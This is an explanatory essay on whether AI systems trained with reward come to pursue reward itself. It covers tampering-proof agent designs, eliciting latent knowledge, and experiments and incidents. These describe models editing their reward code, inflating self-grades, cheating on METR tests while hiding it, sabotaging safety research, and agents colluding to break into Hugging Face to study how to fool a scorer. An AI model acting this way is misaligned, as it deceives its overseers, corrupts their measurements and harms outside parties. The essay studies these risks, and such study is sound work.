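$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The value of the action no longer includes the reward. The agent now judges each state by its current beliefs about what is valuable, so it can't raise the value of a plan by changing the reward signal. The chess agent rates losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and prefers the level position.

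The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. They also explain why designers shouldn't build an agent that uses the last formula from the start. If such an agent updated $C$ after each reward, it would expect its future self to pursue a somewhat different goal, which would give it a reason to avoid learning.

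### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave sequences of actions, such as the assistant's 1,000 days of actions, for later work. Their three main assumptions are that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensors are working properly, that the agent always has at least one permitted action, and that the sensors don't become distorted unless the agent deliberately distorts them.

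The agreement between the beliefs is hard to arrange, because designers would need to assign the candidate utility functions probabilities $C(u)$ that match the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest running the agent in a few situations that the designers know are free of tampering, and solving for the probabilities that fit. They tried this in a toy world with five inner states, four possible conditions of the sensor, seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions, and two well-chosen situations were enough to find the probabilities. A reward maximiser in the same world always chose the condition in which the sensor reported the highest reward, while the new agent chose from the permitted actions, which under most settings involved no distortion.

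A real agent would have far more than ten candidates, and its probabilities would never match exactly. If one set of beliefs gave a score of 0.9 a probability of 0.700 and the other gave it 0.701, the condition would forbid an ordinary honest report. The designers would have to allow some tolerance, and a capable agent might find a way to tamper within it. Everitt and Hutter list the effect of such approximations among their open questions.

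The condition can also permit a distortion by accident. In the level chess position, every candidate expects a reward of 0, so a sensor that always reports 0 meets the condition, although the agent would gain nothing by breaking its sensor this way.

The choice of candidates matters even more. One possible utility function for the assistant is "the operator wants a 1 in the memory cell". No reward the assistant could receive would count against this candidate, whether or not anyone has tampered. If the candidate starts with a high enough probability, the assistant will install the device because it believes the operator wants it to. Everitt and Hutter hope that such candidates would start with too little probability to matter, and they suggest ways to exclude them, but they have no general solution. Cohen's magic box raised the same difficulty, since the agent's experience was consistent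 with the reward being either the number on the box or the number its camera recorded.

### Reports on what the sensors miss

All these designs need to get an answer from the agent's model to a question such as "Is the operator well served?" Researchers now mostly study a version in which a trained AI system has to answer in words. This version is called eliciting latent knowledge, and Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced it in 2021. The aim is to train a capable system to report what it believes, including about things the people asking can't check.

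*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers people's questions about the weather. The reporter learns that the wind sensor has jammed and now always reads "no wind". If its trainers check its answers against another weather station, a capable reporter will ignore the jammed sensor and estimate the wind from the remaining measurements. But if the trainers ask whether the sun was shining, and have no measurement of sunshine, they can't reward a true answer directly.

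Friedl and colleagues show that correct feedback can give a system an incentive to answer honestly in some circumstances. But they also prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true.

Suppose the firm asks two assistants every evening whether the suppliers have been paid. One reports what its model implies, and the other reports what the operator would conclude from the records she can see. As long as her records are accurate, both assistants give the same answers and get the same rewards, so training does not favour either one. Their answers first differ when a payment fails without leaving a trace in her records, so she needs the assistant to tell her about it.

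This result is about certainty, and it doesn't show that training is likely to produce dishonest systems. It also leaves room for methods that examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites several earlier findings that models often contain relevant knowledge their answers don't reliably express. For example, researchers have found patterns in a model's internal activity that help predict whether a statement is true, even when the model's text is misleading.

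*Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Mallen and colleagues tested such methods on language models they had trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They used linear probes, simple statistical tools for reading information from a model's internal activity. Probes in the middle layers often recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one. This is encouraging for a firm that wants to know what its assistant really believes about the invoices, but researchers can check a probe only on questions where they already know the answer.

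*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling the model, during training, the quality of the evaluation each answer will get, which varies from poor to good. In use, the model is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The firm could train its assistant with some scores from an operator who only glanced at the ledger and others from an auditor who checked the bank statements, and then ask for the answer that would satisfy someone who could see everything. The model would have to extrapolate correctly to an evaluator that nobody could provide during training. It might learn only to satisfy the best auditor used in training, and the theorem by Friedl and colleagues suggests that rewards for its answers can't rule this out.

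Some of the strongest reported results are for models that hide what they can do. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes work on password-locked models, which show a certain ability only when the prompt contains a trigger word. Researchers recovered almost all of the hidden ability by training the models on worked examples from a weaker model, then rewarding them according to the weaker model's judgements. But the paper also notes that researchers have tested these techniques on models that were not built to resist them. Finding out what an assistant knows might be much harder if it wanted to hide unpaid invoices.

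A reliable reporter could fill the gap left by the unwritten `describe` function, but even that would not complete a world-model goal, because the assistant's planner could still exploit the reporter's mistakes about futures unlike any in the researchers' tests.

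## Do AI systems trained with reward pursue the reward itself?

The agents in these theorems all have a planner that uses a utility function, or a set of beliefs about one. A language model contains no `value` function that a programmer wrote. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which developers adjust during training, partly using reward. Once training ends, the model usually receives no reward. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but whether a trained model pursues reward depends on what its training produced, which researchers have to find out from evidence.

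### How reward changes a network

Suppose the bookkeeping assistant is a network that its developers train with a policy-gradient method, a common way of using reward to train language models. Each morning the network assigns a probability to every way of spending the day, and the computer picks one at random according to those probabilities. In the evening the operator types a score. A training program then adjusts the network's weights to make that day's choice more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

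Say there are three options. An accurate report scores 0.9, a padded one scores 0.3, and fitting the device to the cable brings a score of 1 (ignoring the day's lost work). Let $\theta_i$ be the strength of the network's tendency towards option $i$, $\pi_i$ the option's probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. In the simplest version of the method, the average change in $\theta_i$ is proportional to

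$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

If the network starts out equally likely to write either report and has a one-in-a-million chance of fitting the device, its average score is 0.6. The push towards the accurate report is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the push towards the device is 0.000001 × 0.4 = 0.0000004. Over 1,000 days, there is at most about a 0.1% chance that the assistant ever tries the device. It will almost certainly become a reliable writer of accurate reports, even if nothing inside it ever compares the two options.

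AIXI could predict from its programs that the device would bring more reward, and fit it without trying it first. The training program makes no such prediction, because it only strengthens or weakens what the network has already done. With enough trials, the assistant would find the device by chance, and the same rule would then make tampering a habit. A network that can reason about plans might also think of the device before trying it, and we can't tell from the formula what it would do then.

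### Turner's argument

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that training a system with reward will not usually make it care mainly about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward.

His main example is a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the button press strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that wants rubbish in the bin therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as the realistic agent of Everitt and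 colleagues protects its utility function.

Turner argues that although training selects systems that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red objects all do equally well in training. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals that pursue reproductive success as such. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume very thorough exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

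Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and then wirehead, unless its reward were something like a constant, but he doubts that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. He also expects capable systems to have some weaker desires for reward, as many people do. In a note added in 2023, he restricts the essay to policy-gradient methods, and in the essay he says that he had not yet analysed what happens when the network starts out as a language model.

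That omission matters for today's language models. The robot can't reason about reward until it has learned a good deal about its world, and by then it may already have the goal of putting rubbish in bins. A language model, however, learns about rewards, exams and cheating AI systems from text before it is trained with reward. Some of its early reasoning about a task may concern how the answer will be scored, and training can strengthen that reasoning whenever it leads to higher reward. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce one.

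### Byrnes's reply

Others objected that Turner had generalised from one family of algorithms. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a LessWrong user looking for proofs or experiments cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's examples include AlphaZero, which searches ahead through possible moves for ones that lead to a win. AlphaZero is rewarded for winning, so it is more like AIXI than like the rubbish robot.

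Byrnes thinks the answer depends on the kind of reinforcement learning. Turner mostly had in mind methods that strengthen past behaviour directly, whereas Byrnes studies systems like the one in his reward button proposal, which rate plans with a learned value function. As he explains in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the reward function corrects these ratings only after a plan has run. Training makes the ratings match the reward function where the system has experience, but the two can differ widely for a plan unlike anything it has tried. If the plan is to rewrite the reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent it.

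Byrnes takes his clearest example from people. Many avoid a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be very rewarding. Some alcoholics take Disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect changes their reward function to match their values. A planning system can likewise protect a desire by avoiding experiences that would change it. Byrnes doubts that this protection would be complete, because an imperfect judge will repeatedly reward the wrong thing during training, and each such reward moves the value function a little closer to whatever actually produces the reward.

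In the discussion of his reward button proposal, Byrnes says that he and Turner are both right. Turner denies that every advanced system must end up wanting the button pressed, while Byrnes claims that a designer can produce a system that wants this by training it carefully. These claims are compatible, so whether a particular system pursues the reward itself is an empirical question.

Language models don't fully fit either picture. Byrnes argues that they get most of their abilities and character from imitating human text, so their kind behaviour is some evidence of real kindness. He adds that a growing share comes from reward, and that callous behaviour has increased with it.

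### Experiments on tampering and cheating

In an early test, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist of its own work. The paper then put the model in a setting where it could edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never been trained to do. It did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials.

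People drew opposite lessons from this result. Some were worried that the behaviour appeared at all, since it had spread from flattery to tampering without direct encouragement. Turner counts the result in favour of his view, because a system whose final goal was reward should have edited its reward function nearly every time it could. However, the model was much weaker than those of 2026, and it may often have failed to notice the opportunity or to see what the edit would achieve.

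In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests and trained it with reward on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be cheated on. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims and cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help with code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

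Sabotage earned the model nothing in these tests, so a desire for reward doesn't explain it well, and neither does a narrow habit of cheating on programming tests. More plausibly, the model had learned something broader about how a system that cheats behaves. In another version of the experiment, the researchers used inoculation prompting, which gave the model permission to cheat during training. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Both models had earned reward for cheating but generalised from it differently, so the reward alone can't have determined what they came to want.

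### Models that grade themselves

The experiment closest to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, in Africa and Ting's *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), lets a language model set its own reward. The paper first proves, much as Ring and Orseau argued, that if a system can always get the maximum reward by tampering and gets less for any honest action, its best policy is to tamper at every step, however heavily it discounts the future. Like the results on AIXI, this proof identifies the best policy for the reward but doesn't establish whether training will find it.

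To test this, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, the reward was an outside measure of the answer's quality. In the "Honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them had to come from whether the grade determined the reward.

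When the Llama model graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while their measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both figures were around 0.20. On average, the models' grades exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral still solved arithmetic problems with 75% accuracy while giving itself inflated grades, so tampering did not always replace doing the task.

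Part of the inflation on summaries had nothing to do with reward, since models in the Honest condition also overrated their summaries by about 0.55. The quality measure, ROUGE, counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good sentence in different words can score very low. A model that rated such a sentence 0.75 might not be badly overconfident. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is a fairer estimate of what the link to reward added.

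This is wireheading, but it is weak evidence that the models had reward as a goal, because a fixed habit of writing high grades would explain all of it. In the formula for the assistant's training, the device had almost no influence because the assistant almost never tried it. Language models, however, often write high grades even before they are trained with reward, so the update rule can strengthen that behaviour from the start. In the Selfgrade condition, nothing favoured good summaries over bad ones, so training did nothing to maintain their quality.

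To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers could also tell the model after training that a grade of 0 would now earn the most reward. A model that wanted reward and believed them would write 0, while a model with the habit would keep writing 1. Africa and Ting also suggest that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, to influence whether people trust or deploy them.

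### Cheating without any reward

Cheating has become common enough to distort measurements of what the leading models can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed.

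| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given, and beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The cheating was concentrated in the runs that mattered most to the estimate, as the size of the range shows. Discarding those runs left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

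METR, an outside organisation, set the test, and its scores did not change the model's weights. A system that cared only about the total reward it received would therefore have had no reason to cheat, unless it believed it was still in training. The cheating is consistent with a habit from training, or with a desire for whatever a scorer would count as success. The second explanation is close to the spillway motive that Anders proposed.

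Some of the cheating may simply reflect how the tasks were worded. METR believes that prompts and task wording can influence the rate. If a task says "make the tests pass", a model that uses a shortcut to make them pass has arguably done what it was told. This explanation doesn't apply where the instructions ruled out the shortcut. It also doesn't fit well with the model sometimes concealing its misbehaviour, since a model that had merely misunderstood the task would have had no reason to hide what it did.

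### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined around 1,300 records of the agents’ actions and reasoning. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

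Each agent's task was to break into a program through one particular weakness, which was impossible for an estimated 30–40% of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they could produce the required answers. But they believed that a scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended weakness, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems.

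Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives that appeared in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 agents, an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and they caught the same AI system making errors elsewhere in the investigation.

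Nearly all these agents were concerned with how their work would be scored. They worked for days to satisfy a rule that they wrongly believed the scorer would check. AIXI would also act on a mistaken belief like this, since it plans from predictions, but its plans aim at a number that it will receive as a percept. The agents in this test expected to stop running once they had submitted an answer. If they wanted a good score, they wanted a fact about the world that they would never observe, which fits poorly with a goal defined over sensory input.

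Some agents also ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that others could learn about the scorer, and some described this as altruism. An agent that wanted only its own score would not normally do this. Several had little to lose, though, because they had already concluded that their own chances of success were close to zero. One researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to work with other agents, so a habit of teamwork may explain much of this behavior.

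Misunderstanding explains very little of this behavior. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task, and a few raised ethical doubts, but they rarely acted differently as a result. The fact that the tasks were impossible probably mattered more. An agent with a strong trained tendency to keep trying, and no permitted way to succeed, may end up studying the scorer because it has nothing else left to try. If so, the agents studied the scorer out of persistence, and they might have shown much less interest in the scorer on tasks they could solve.

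### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) defines fitness-seeking as a broader family of unintended motives that centre on performing well in training and evaluation. A reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, the stretch of activity that training scores together. Another system might want training to reinforce each individual action, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. All three goals are simple and lead to good results in training, so training by itself gives little reason to expect one over another. Only some of them could count as sensory goals, since being deployed is a fact about the world.

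Redwood Research expects fitness-seekers to be safer in several ways than schemers, whose copies all share a long-term goal that requires control of the world's resources. Developers can often satisfy fitness-seekers with few resources, which is the basis of Redwood's proposal for satiation. A reward-seeker cares only about its own episode, so it would report another copy's misconduct if the report earned reward. It also has no reason to wait for a better opportunity, so its cheating should show up early.

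Fitness-seekers could still contribute to a catastrophe. A system that tries to do well only where someone might check will produce safety research that looks better than it is, as the assistant did with its 20-year plan against fraud. Redwood Research calls this Potemkin work and thinks it is already a substantial risk. Because such a system is easy to satisfy, an outsider or another AI can also bribe it. Its motives may change while it is in use, for instance if one copy adopts an ambitious aim and spreads it to others through shared files or messages. A sufficiently capable fitness-seeker might also take control by force, since that could be the most reliable way to secure even a modest reward.

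The essay describes itself as speculative and calls current systems' misbehaviour somewhat incoherent. It also offers other explanations for careless work. A model may never have learned good habits for tasks that are hard to check, because training gave it little useful feedback on them, or it may not be trying very hard. Unlike either of these models, a fitness-seeker would put effort into guessing how someone might check the work.

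The agents' interest in the scorer during the Hugging Face incident supports the account, because a fitness-seeking motive would produce such interest. Their cooperation is harder to reconcile with selfish reward-seeking. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting people to what the others were doing, and none did so. But a selfish agent might also have stayed silent, because nobody had offered a reward for reporting.

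### Telling the explanations apart

Catching a model cheating does little to identify its motive. Suppose researchers think the model is equally likely to be pursuing high scores or to have only a habit of taking shortcuts. Suppose also that it would cheat on a certain task with probability 0.9 if it pursues high scores and 0.8 if it has only the habit. If it cheats, the probability that it pursues high scores rises only from 50% to 53%.

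A better test makes the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the operator tells the assistant clearly that she needs accurate accounts, and the assistant then discovers that a fault in the scoring program gives 1 to a blank report and 0 to anything else. An assistant that wanted high scores would probably file the blank report, say with probability 0.9. An assistant that took shortcuts out of habit would have no reason to, so the probability that it would file one might be 0.1. A blank report would therefore raise the probability that the assistant wants high scores from 53% to about 91%.

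Other changes to the situation would help to identify the remaining explanations:

| Explanation of the cheating | What should change the behaviour | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or a high score is a final goal | A change in what earns the score | A clearer statement of what the user wants |
| A trained habit | Further training, or a task where the trick doesn't fit | A change in what earns the score |
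| A misread task | A clearer statement of what the user wants | News that nobody will use the score afterwards |
| A means to another end, such as deployment | News that nobody will use the score afterwards | A clearer statement of what the user wants |

Turner has proposed a demanding version of the test with the faulty scorer. He would accept that a system is a reward optimizer if, across varied tasks, it chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The preference would have to come from ordinary training, with no instruction to maximise reward, and the system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. None of the experiments or incidents described here meets all these conditions. Many of them involve cheating on a task, which Turner regards as different from pursuing the signal.

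A system's written reasoning is useful but ambiguous evidence. If a model writes that it should do something "to get a higher reward", it may want the reward, want something the reward leads to, be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or be repeating what it has read about AI systems. The labels on the 100 agents' reasoning are ambiguous in the same way, even if the labelling is accurate.

Redwood Research suggests what it calls honest tests, in which developers reward a system for evidence of its own dangerous motives. A reward-seeker that doesn't care about deployment should provide that evidence, while a schemer has a strong reason to stay silent. The test could become less informative if developers withdrew every model that confessed and trained new ones until none did, because they might end up with models that had the same motives but no longer admitted them.

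A fall in the rate of cheating would raise a similar problem. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

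Training records could also help by showing when a behaviour first appeared and which rewards strengthened it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents like the Hugging Face attack and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. These investigations would look for the motives behind an incident and how training and deployment produced those motives. The investigation of that attack did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.
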